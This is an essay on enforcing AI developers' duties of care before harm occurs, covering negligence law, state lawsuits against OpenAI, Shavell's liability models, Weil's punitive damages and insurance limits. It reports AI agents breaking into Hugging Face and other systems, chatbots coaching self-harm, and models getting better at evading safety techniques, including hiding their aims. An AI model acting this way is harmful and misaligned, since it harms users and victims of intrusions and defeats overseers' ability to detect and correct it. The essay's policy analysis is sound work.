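# Enforcing AI developers' duties of care before harm occurs

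## Duties of care and how they are usually enforced

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, surgeons to their patients, and manufacturers to the people who use their products. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, courts mostly enforce these duties after harm has occurred. Someone gets hurt and sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant should have been more careful and, if so, how much it has to pay. Lawyers call this ex post liability.

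Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, fit this arrangement poorly. No payment could make up for some of the harms people fear from their models, such as mass deaths. This has led to interest in enforcement before harm (also called ex ante enforcement), which means legal action against carelessness that has not yet caused the harm the duty guards against. Whether the state can do this, and whether the result still counts as a duty of care, depends a good deal on how the ordinary law works.

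### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the civil wrong of hurting someone by breaking a duty of care. The person suing has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Suppose a café owner takes a delivery through a cellar hatch in the sidewalk and goes home without closing it. A woman walking past after dark falls in and breaks her wrist. The owner owed her a duty, because anyone who opens a hole in a sidewalk has to think about the people who walk there. The owner breached it, because a careful person would have shut the hatch or put a barrier around it. Causation has two parts. The woman would not have fallen if the hatch had been shut, and a fall is the sort of accident that makes leaving a hatch open careless. American lawyers call the second part proximate cause, and it rules out liability for freak consequences. The damage is the broken wrist, the hospital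 bill and the lost wages.

Suppose instead that she sees the hole and steps round it, as does everyone else until the owner comes back in the morning. The owner owed the same duty and broke it in the same way for the same number of hours. But a negligence claim fails because nobody has suffered any damage, which is the fourth element. The third element, causation, is also missing because the open hatch caused no injury.

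Enforcing a duty of care only after someone is hurt works tolerably well for hatches. There are so many hatches that someone eventually falls into an open one. The owner pays damages, insurers raise their premiums, and other owners start shutting their hatches, including careless owners who have not yet had an accident. This works only if accidents happen regularly and each is small enough to pay for.

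A state that sues in negligence has to go through the same four steps. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, contains a standard negligence count. Florida asserts that OpenAI had a duty to take all reasonable precautions when it designed and sold ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI breached this duty through an unsafe design, inadequate testing and a failure to warn, and that these breaches were the proximate cause of mental and emotional harm, violence and death in Florida.

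Florida alleges that OpenAI skimped on testing. If so, OpenAI was careless on the day it released the model, whether or not any user was later harmed. But without the deaths and injuries, Florida would have no negligence claim. The same is true of the next count, gross negligence, which covers conduct so reckless that it shows indifference to other people's lives. Florida refers there to a "clear and present danger", but it still seeks damages for injuries that Floridians have already suffered.

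### Private claims and public enforcement

In the café example, the owner owes the duty to particular people. The woman with the broken wrist decides whether to sue, has to prove her case, and keeps any damages. If she chooses not to sue, nobody else can enforce the duty on her behalf just because open hatches are dangerous.

A legislature can also write a duty into a statute and have a public body enforce it. A city might require a barrier around any open hatch and send inspectors to fine owners who leave one off. Britain did something similar for internet platforms in its Online Safety Act, which a regulator enforces. The aim may be the same as in negligence, to prevent injuries, but the state chooses whom to pursue, any fine goes to the state, and the legislature can define the violation so that nobody has to be hurt first.

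Five tools come up again and again in proposals for AI:

- Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay a victim for harm already done.
- A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker pays to the state.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
- A regulator's order does similar work, except that an agency issues it under powers from a statute.
- Pre-approval reverses the starting point, so that nobody may carry on an activity until a regulator has permitted it.

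Only damages depend on harm by definition. The other four can in principle come first.

The line between private and public enforcement is less clear in real cases. Florida's attorney general, a public official, claims the power to bring common-law claims, including negligence, whenever the public interest requires. The attorney general has combined those claims in one document with claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection statute that works quite differently from negligence. Under the definition the attorney general quotes, a practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. A willful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and "willful" covers a company that should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Under that wording, a state could arguably sue over a false promise of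 safety well before anyone died from relying on it.

### How states enforce child-safety duties online

In practice, the states have waited for harm to occur before suing. Florida sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. It was the first state to sue OpenAI over an allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). The ten counts are four under the consumer-protection statute, two for negligence and gross negligence, two for strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness), one for fraudulent misrepresentation, and one for public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares).

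The alleged harms are mostly injuries to identifiable people. One is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had long conversations with ChatGPT about ending his life. Another is the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who took a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had described as safe. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that ChatGPT's answers helped a student who killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in 2025. Other allegations include behavioral addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers, and the collection of personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

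These are all allegations, and OpenAI disputes the most important one, that ChatGPT helped cause the shooting. Ars Technica reported that the company has insisted ChatGPT merely gave the Florida State gunman factual information and is not responsible for the shooting. A defendant in OpenAI's position would expect to contest causation, because a person fired the gun.

Florida sued after a series of private lawsuits and warnings from state attorneys general. Raine's family filed suit in California in August 2025. In the same week, 44 state attorneys general warned a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop hurting children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). More families sued that November. In December, the signatories of a second bipartisan letter cited "numerous incidents of harm",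 according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Florida opened an investigation on April 9, 2026, according to a timeline in the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). The widow of a man killed at Florida State sued on May 10, and Nelson's parents sued two days later. Florida filed its suit less than three weeks after that.

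The state acted late, more than thirteen months after the Florida State shooting and nine after the Raine suit. For the details of individual deaths, the attorney general largely cites press reports or complaints that families had already filed. Early private claims had also made chat logs public. Using this material makes sense for an office with limited staff, and it strengthens the case. But although public enforcement does not in principle require a victim, this case relied on harm that had already occurred.

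The history of GPT-4o illustrates this delay. The Florida Attorney General alleges that in the spring of 2024 OpenAI moved the model's launch forward to beat a Google release, and replaced months of safety testing with a single week. The complaint cites a July 2024 news story about the rushed testing, so the alleged carelessness was public within a couple of months. No state sued over it then. Florida sued about two years after the launch, by which time, it alleges, Raine, Nelson and several others who were harmed had been using the model. This does not prove that a state could have won a case in 2024, when it might have lacked the legal theory, the evidence or the inclination. But the alleged carelessness was already public, and Florida sued only after more people had been hurt.

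The next suits came on October 14, 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They rely on consumer-protection statutes and public nuisance, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*. Much of the substance resembles Florida's suit. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others.

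The new allegations concern AI agents, which are models that act on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 3 a coalition of 15 states demanded an account of the break-in from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa went to court ten weeks later, which was quick compared with the chatbot cases, even though no one has alleged that the break-in physically hurt anybody. The eight states combined the hacking with claims about injured children rather than suing over it alone. A month later, California made the break-in the center of its own case, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

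These suits mention catastrophic risk, but as a secondary point. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Idaho's list of what the public has suffered, which includes lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Florida argues that ChatGPT is defectively designed, which requires weighing its dangers against its benefits. The Florida Attorney General counts human extinction among those dangers, citing Altman's own remarks, but the next paragraph of the complaint begins "More immediately" and returns to suicide and violence. This emphasis is sound legal strategy, because deaths that have already happened satisfy the damage element and a possible future extinction does not.

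### What the states ask for

Florida wants damages (including punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct), civil penalties for each willful violation, and permanent injunctions. One injunction would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their verified consent. Another would stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. On the nuisance count, Florida asks for abatement, which means removing whatever causes the nuisance. This part of the case looks forward, since it aims to "halt the threat of future harm", but the future harm it refers to is more of the harm already alleged.

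The eight states likewise seek penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), in some of the filings they also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A court that granted this request would be running something close to a pre-approval system, on the basis of a consumer-protection claim about a chatbot. It is very doubtful that a judge would go that far, but the request shows attorneys general trying to extend an after-the-fact tool to harm that has not happened.

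OpenAI responds that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers and reminders to take a break, and that states should work on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company has a point about the method, because a lawsuit binds only its defendant and addresses past conduct. The Associated Press noted that every allegation in the eight suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

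Enforcing a duty through lawsuits after harm occurs can work, given time. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The system is supposed to produce money and changed conduct, and here it produced both, but only after the harm had become widespread enough for almost every state to have a claim.

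### The Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has been considering a more direct route, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). The phrase comes from negligence law, but the bill would put it in a federal statute. Under the version that the Senate passed in 2024, which never became law, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, would have enforced this duty. State attorneys general could have enforced only some of the bill's other requirements. A regulator with the power to enforce the duty could in principle act on a careless design without first finding a child it had injured.

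Congress also cannot agree on the duty of care. In June 2026 the House passed its own kids online safety package by 267 votes to 117 with the duty removed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In the latest reported step, on August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee voted unanimously to send the Kids Online Safety Act to the Senate floor. Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the two chambers would still have to settle their differences.

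Even this bill, like the lawsuits, grew out of years of injuries to children. People get hurt, families sue, attorneys general write letters and then sue, a company pays and changes its product, and legislators argue over a general rule. Each stage draws on earlier incidents and depends on there being time for the next stage. There may not be time if the first serious incident is also the last one the law can respond to.

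## Why irreversible harm weakens liability after the fact

The case for acting earlier against frontier developers begins with the claim that the threat of damages, which gets café owners to shut their hatches, loses its force when the harm is a catastrophe. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if somebody could sue it, it could pay, and it would still exist by then.
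2. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any developer could pay for.
3. Courts, insurers and companies work out how much care is enough from a long run of accidents. A catastrophe that nobody can undo leaves them no such run.
4. Liability will therefore produce too little care, and the state has to act earlier.

The last line contains two claims, and only the one about too little care follows from the lines above it. Even if lawsuits deter poorly, regulators could do worse, so the argument needs a comparison of the two. Economists worked one out in the 1980s.

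### What a developer stands to lose

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, wrote the problem down as two formulas. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimizes

x + p(x) · h

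which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company looks after its own costs and minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

Here q is the chance that somebody sues after harm, y is the company's assets, and min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two formulas are identical and the company takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, further harm doesn't affect how much care it takes. The law professor Gabriel Weil made the same point in the magazine Noema, arguing that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the damage gets.

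Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion, and its models have a 0.2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion. A precaution that cut the probability to 0.1% would reduce society's expected loss by 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year. It would reduce the developer's expected loss by only 0.1% of $200 billion, or $0.2 billion a year, because the developer can't lose more than its assets. A developer that thinks only about liability will therefore pay for the precaution only if it costs less than $0.2 billion a year. It would skip a precaution costing $1 billion a year, even though the expected benefit to society is five times that.

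The gap widens as the harm grows. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the precaution is worth $10 billion a year to society but still only $0.2 billion to the developer. If the developer also has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, the precaution is worth only $0.1 billion a year to it.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for a catastrophe whether or not it was careful. Negligence gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because a developer that takes the precaution has met its duty and owes nothing. It therefore avoids the entire expected liability of $0.4 billion a year (0.2% of $200 billion). This is twice the saving under strict liability, but still only 8% of what the precaution is worth to society.

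The $200 billion figure may be too low. The Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation at $1.25 trillion. If a developer stood to lose $1.5 trillion, the precaution would be worth $1.5 billion a year to it, and it would still skip the precaution if it cost between $1.5 billion and $5 billion.

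But victims could not collect $1.5 trillion. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and much of it would vanish on the day the company's model caused a catastrophe. Other creditors would also have claims on what was left. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Shareholders would still lose the $1.5 trillion, so the fear of losing it might make a developer more careful than its collectible assets suggest. The amount that deters a developer probably lies between its collectible assets and its market value.

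The lack of repeated accidents would be a problem even if developers could pay for the harm. In the example, a developer that skips the precaution has about a 98% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with about 99% for one that takes it. Nobody could tell the careful company from the careless one from their records, and no court would have had a reason to rule on whether the precaution was necessary.

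In Shavell's basic model, a missing accident record does not weaken liability, because companies already know the odds of an accident and respond to them. When he relaxes that assumption, a company that underestimates the danger takes even less care than its limited assets would lead it to take, while one that overestimates the danger takes more. So a missing accident record could lead a developer to take either less care or more. Underestimation is not obviously the problem at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a developer can take a risk very seriously and still bear only a small part of the resulting harm.

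### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (*Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984) names four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through lawsuits or through rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier developers, some of these factors favor lawsuits and others favor rules.

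**Knowledge of the risk** mostly favors liability. A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model behaved in internal tests and what its engineers are worried about, and liability lets the developer decide how much care to take. A regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, and Shavell shows that even the best single standard will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. This objection is serious when the regulator is overseeing how people cut down trees in their backyards, one of his examples, but weaker when it is overseeing a handful of AI companies, because it could examine each one separately.

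Developers also don't know everything about their own models. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline as a result", as Nolan reported. That weakens the case for leaving everything to the developer, though it doesn't mean that a regulator would know any better. Regulation works best where good precautions need little inside knowledge, as with the rules Shavell mentions on pasteurizing milk and carrying explosives through tunnels. Keeping AI agents off the open internet while they practice cyberattacks seems to be a precaution of this kind, but deciding how much testing would reveal a model's hidden aims seems to need more inside knowledge.

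**Ability to pay** favors rules set in advance, for the reasons in the worked example. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) treats inability to pay as a problem particularly for small firms, but it can also arise for trillion-dollar companies because it depends on the size of a firm's assets compared with the harm. Shavell pointed out that even a large firm can do far more damage than it could pay for, and his examples include nuclear accidents and widely used drugs with harmful side effects.

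**The chance of escaping a lawsuit** depends on the type of harm. Shavell worried about harm that is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Some AI harms fit this description. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, OpenAI did not discover the July break-in at Hugging Face until days afterward. If a developer can miss its own agents' intrusion for days, outsiders may never trace a smaller one. If someone used a chatbot's help to build a weapon, the victims would have to work out which chatbot it was and then persuade a court that the developer was responsible as well as the attacker.

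After a disaster costing trillions of dollars, investigators would search hard for the cause, and there would be few suspects. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes a lawsuit more likely, up to the point where there may be no functioning court or nobody left to sue.

**Administrative cost** favors liability. Courts do nothing until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check compliance all the time. If companies took enough care to prevent every accident, liability would cost nothing to administer, but regulation would cost as much as ever. In a later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell adds that because courts examine so few cases, they can examine each one more closely. For frontier AI this advantage is small, since an agency with a budget of $100 million a year would cost 2% of what the one precaution in the example is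 worth.

Knowledge and administrative cost favor lawsuits, ability to pay favors rules in advance, and the chance of escaping a lawsuit could favor either. For a catastrophe, though, ability to pay probably outweighs the other factors, because a company that can pay only 4% of the harm has much less incentive to prevent it, however much it knows.

### Using liability and regulation together

A legislature does not have to choose. In Shavell's model a company can face a minimum standard before it acts and a lawsuit if it does harm, and he works out when the combination is worth having. In his numerical example, an accident could cost anywhere between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the company. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. A regulator acting without any help from liability would do best to make every company spend $86.12 on care. The picture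 changes when companies also face lawsuits:

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better of the two if used alone | Best minimum spending alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

If companies have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, fear of a lawsuit leads most of them to spend more than the required minimum of $70. The minimum affects only companies whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000. If companies have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, none spends more than the minimum, so liability adds nothing. "Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation: Substitutes or Complements?" (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, *American Economic Review*, 1990) also examines the choice between liability and regulation.

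A developer that caused an AI catastrophe would expect to pay a smaller share of the harm than any company in this table. The most dangerous company, in the bottom row, still expects to pay 30% of the harm it causes (half of $60,000, out of $100,000). The developer in the $5 trillion example expects to pay 4%, even if a lawsuit is certain. On Shavell's reasoning, liability would do very little to prevent that catastrophe, and prevention would depend almost entirely on rules set in advance.

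The same developer also causes harm it can easily pay for, such as the deaths and injuries in Florida's complaint. Liability still gives it a reason to prevent such harm, and better testing might reduce both kinds of harm. The model therefore supports adding early enforcement to liability rather than replacing it.

It also assumes that the regulator knows the average harm and exactly how much each extra dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident. Nobody has those numbers for frontier AI. Without them, a regulator might require an expensive precaution that achieves nothing or overlook a cheap one that would reduce the risk.

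### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts most of the argument against ordinary liability, including that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation "would not be feasible". But he thinks courts can fix this by collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could enforce an award for it. If a developer caused a smaller accident that it could pay for, and the accident revealed that it had also been running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

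The aim, as Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the earlier example, a 0.2% annual chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. The developer, which has $200 billion, already expects to pay $0.4 billion of that, leaving a gap of $9.6 billion a year. If the same carelessness also causes a smaller accident about once every ten years, a court would have to add $96 billion to the damages each time to close the gap, which the developer could pay.

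If the precaution halves the chance of the smaller accidents as well as the catastrophe, it saves the developer $4.8 billion a year in expected punitive damages on top of the original $0.2 billion. The total of $5 billion equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer has the full incentive to take it.

This solution is elegant, but it assumes that preventing the smaller accidents also makes the catastrophe less likely. A developer could earn the same $4.8 billion by halving the smaller accidents while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. In the discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil conceded that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate these warning shots "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He answers that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely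 the smaller harm is tied to the uninsurable one, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Someone would have to estimate that connection, along with the size and probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil hopes that AI safety researchers will do the initial work. But a jury would then need much the same estimates that a regulator needs, so his proposal gives up much of the advantage in knowledge that liability is supposed to have. It would also produce some awards that an appeals court would be unlikely to uphold. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, an extra $96 billion would be 1,920 times the compensation.

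Weil's proposal also doesn't cover near misses that injure nobody, because a court would have no damages to add to. Someone who steps around an open hatch, for example, has no negligence claim. The proposal therefore depends on accidents that are large enough to support a lawsuit but small enough for the developer to survive.

Despite this, Weil still supports liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. By February 2026 he was combining strict liability, punitive damages, and a requirement to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026).

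### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake. Suppose the law made the developer in the example buy $1 trillion of cover on top of its own $200 billion. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $1 billion a year, and an insurer that could verify it might cut the premium by about that much. If it did, the precaution would be worth $1.2 billion a year to the developer, six times as much as before. An insurer with $1 trillion at risk would also have good reason to send in its own experts.

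Finding an insurer is the obvious difficulty. In the registration statement for its share sale, published in October 2026 and amended on November 10, Anthropic warned investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI-related incident, according to Nolan, who quoted the October version. The warning remains in the November version, which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits cite in a lawsuit against five developers. Anthropic added that insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related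 incident'*.

In this passage, a leading developer admitted to people who were about to buy its shares that insurance may not be able to cover the worst case. The passage is not a forecast, since companies list every risk they can think of in these documents.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a much smaller bill, the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright case, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage altogether. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Several start-ups are trying to fill the gap by helping insurers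 price AI risk. An employee of one, writing for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, left open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal maneuvers to shield their customers from liability.

A legislature could improve matters by requiring developers to buy as much insurance as the market can supply, even though that is less than $5 trillion. But the requirement would have no effect unless the state could penalize or stop uninsured developers before anybody was hurt. Anyone who proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative to early enforcement therefore concedes much of the case for early enforcement.

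### Reputation

Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid disasters. Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could damage customers' trust, according to EconoTimes. Customers can lose trust without a court ruling, even after a near miss that injures nobody, so concern for reputation gives developers a reason to be careful in some cases where Weil's punitive damages cannot.

The threat of losing business adds only limited deterrence against a catastrophe. A company can lose its market value only once, so a developer already bankrupted by lawsuits has no further business to lose. In the example, even the loss of a $1.5 trillion company falls well short of $5 trillion.

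Developers can also lose customers by being slow. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. It also acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safety measures, as Mills reported. Anthropic argued for relying on deterrence in 2024, when California was debating a safety bill called SB 1047, but it has told investors about commercial pressure both for and against caution.

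### A first event with no smaller warning

How much these replies achieve depends on what happens before the catastrophe. If a smaller accident happens every ten years, Weil's extra damages come to $96 billion, which the developer can pay, but at one every fifty years they come to $480 billion and bankrupt the developer again. In this example, the developer can pay only if accidents happen at least once every 21 years or so. If there are none, no court has a case in which to award the extra damages. Weil accepts this, writing in a post for LawAI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks "if warning shots are unlikely".

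For some dangers, there have been many warnings. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Irreplaceable Education Fund lists allegations from 2026 that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A catastrophe caused by agents breaking into computer systems would probably follow many smaller break-ins. Courts would then have many opportunities to use Weil's method, provided the victims suffered enough damage to sue.

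Other dangers might give less warning. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first successful attack could be the catastrophe itself, because earlier failed attempts may stay secret or injure nobody. If a model hid its aims until it could do great damage, no earlier accident would reveal the danger. Nolan reported that Anthropic named concealment among the ways its models have become better at getting around safety techniques, so this possibility deserves some weight.

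When harm is irreversible, punitive damages don't help, and damage to a developer's reputation comes too late to prevent the harm. Of the three, only insurance could still change a developer's behavior, because an insurer sets its premium before any accident. But the insurer would have no claims history to work from, and the loss might be more than the whole industry could pay. A regulator would have no accident record either. It would have to justify its orders with test results and expert estimates, and a developer could reasonably dispute both.

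## Whether carelessness that injures no one is a legal wrong

Punitive damages and compulsory insurance leave the damage requirement in place, so a developer owes no damages until its model hurts someone. Letting people sue over the carelessness itself would be a more direct fix. Courts have considered such claims many times, mostly in cases about asbestos and poisoned water, and have usually rejected them. But most of their reasons apply to private claims for money, so the state has more room to act than the refusals might suggest.

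### Negligence "in the air"

In the classic American case, a man was running for a train when a Long Island Railroad guard pushed him aboard from behind and dislodged his package. It contained fireworks, which exploded on the rails, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales hit Helen Palsgraf, who sued the railroad.

In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928) wrote for New York's highest court that Palsgraf could not recover damages. Quoting a textbook, he wrote that "proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." The guard may have been careless with the package, which was wrapped in newspaper, but nothing about it suggested danger to Palsgraf, who was standing many feet away.

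In Palsgraf, the court had to decide whom the railroad had wronged. The plaintiff was injured, so the court did not have to decide whether carelessness that hurts nobody is a legal wrong. In Cardozo's view, negligence is always carelessness toward a particular person, who sues over a violation of her own right. Negligence in the abstract, he wrote, "is surely not a tort, if indeed it is understandable at all". He thought that letting one person sue over a wrong to another ignored the difference between tort and crime.

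Judge Andrews dissented. He wrote that anyone who speeds down Broadway is negligent, even if they miss an oncoming car "by an inch", and commits a wrong against "the public at large". A careless AI developer might breach a similar duty without hurting anyone. But Andrews thought the public could not sue for money unless the negligence had also caused an injury, as when a dam with badly built foundations breaks and floods the property downstream. The two judges disagreed about whether a near miss is a wrong to everybody, but neither would have awarded damages for one.

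### Asbestos without symptoms

In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed the question more directly in *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co*. The claimants had breathed in asbestos at work and developed pleural plaques, which are patches of thickening on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and don't turn into anything worse, but they show that asbestos, which can cause fatal disease, has entered the body. The employers accepted that they had been negligent, according to Mondaq's *Relief from insurers as pleural plaques ruling is made*, so the main dispute was whether the workers had suffered damage.

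The judges held that they had not. Lord Hoffmann ruled that "proof of damage is an essential element in a claim in negligence," the Law Gazette reported. Plaques might be an injury, but Lord Hope said only a harmful injury counts as damage, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*. The decision reversed 20 years of settled practice.

The workers also pointed to their risk of future disease and their worry about it. The legal scholar Robert Stevens (2007), in *Johnston v NEI*, summarized the ruling as holding that neither is actionable and that a claimant can't combine several non-actionable harms into an actionable one. One worker had developed a psychiatric illness from the worry. He lost too, because his employer could not have foreseen that a person of reasonable fortitude would react that way.

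Under the damage requirement, a court will compensate a worker for the risk of future disease and his anxiety about it only if he already has a real physical injury.

Some other parts of private law, including contract, don't require proof of damage. Stevens found it depressing that the workers would have had "a perfectly good claim" for breach of contract. Contract law is little help against a catastrophe, though, because most of the people a model endangers have no contract with its developer.

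Damage can also be slight. In *Greenway v Johnson Matthey plc* (2019), workers had become sensitized to platinum salts. They had no symptoms, but further exposure risked an allergic reaction, so they could no longer do the same work. The UK Supreme Court counted this as an injury because it left them significantly worse off. If a developer releases a dangerous model and nobody misuses it, nobody is worse off even in this sense.

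### Fear of illness and the cost of checkups

American courts have been more willing to look for a present loss in cases about future illness. In California, the tire company Firestone sent toxic liquid waste to a landfill that did not accept it, and at one point a plant manager abandoned proper disposal because it cost too much. Chemicals, including two known human carcinogens, got into the wells of four neighbors. None of the neighbors had cancer, but each had a higher risk of it, by an amount nobody could quantify. The trial judge awarded them $800,000 for their fear of cancer and $142,975 for future medical checkups.

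In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993), Baxter held for the California Supreme Court that people with no physical injury can generally recover for fear of cancer only if reliable medical opinion shows that they will more likely than not develop it. He admitted that someone with a 20% or 30% chance of cancer could reasonably be afraid. But he reasoned that everybody comes into contact with carcinogens, so almost everybody could sue if reasonable fear were enough. He also worried that insurance would become scarce and that patients would bring claims over medicines that had not hurt them. He made an exception for defendants who act with "oppression, fraud, or malice", in which case the fear need only be serious, genuine and reasonable.

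Baxter was more generous about checkups. A plaintiff can recover their cost without any physical injury if expert testimony shows that the exposure has made them necessary. The court considers how much of the chemical the plaintiff took in, how toxic it is, how serious the disease is, how much the exposure has raised the plaintiff's chance of getting it, and whether early detection would help. Baxter insisted that this "does not create a new tort". A court can award the price of a checkup without predicting whether the plaintiff will get cancer.

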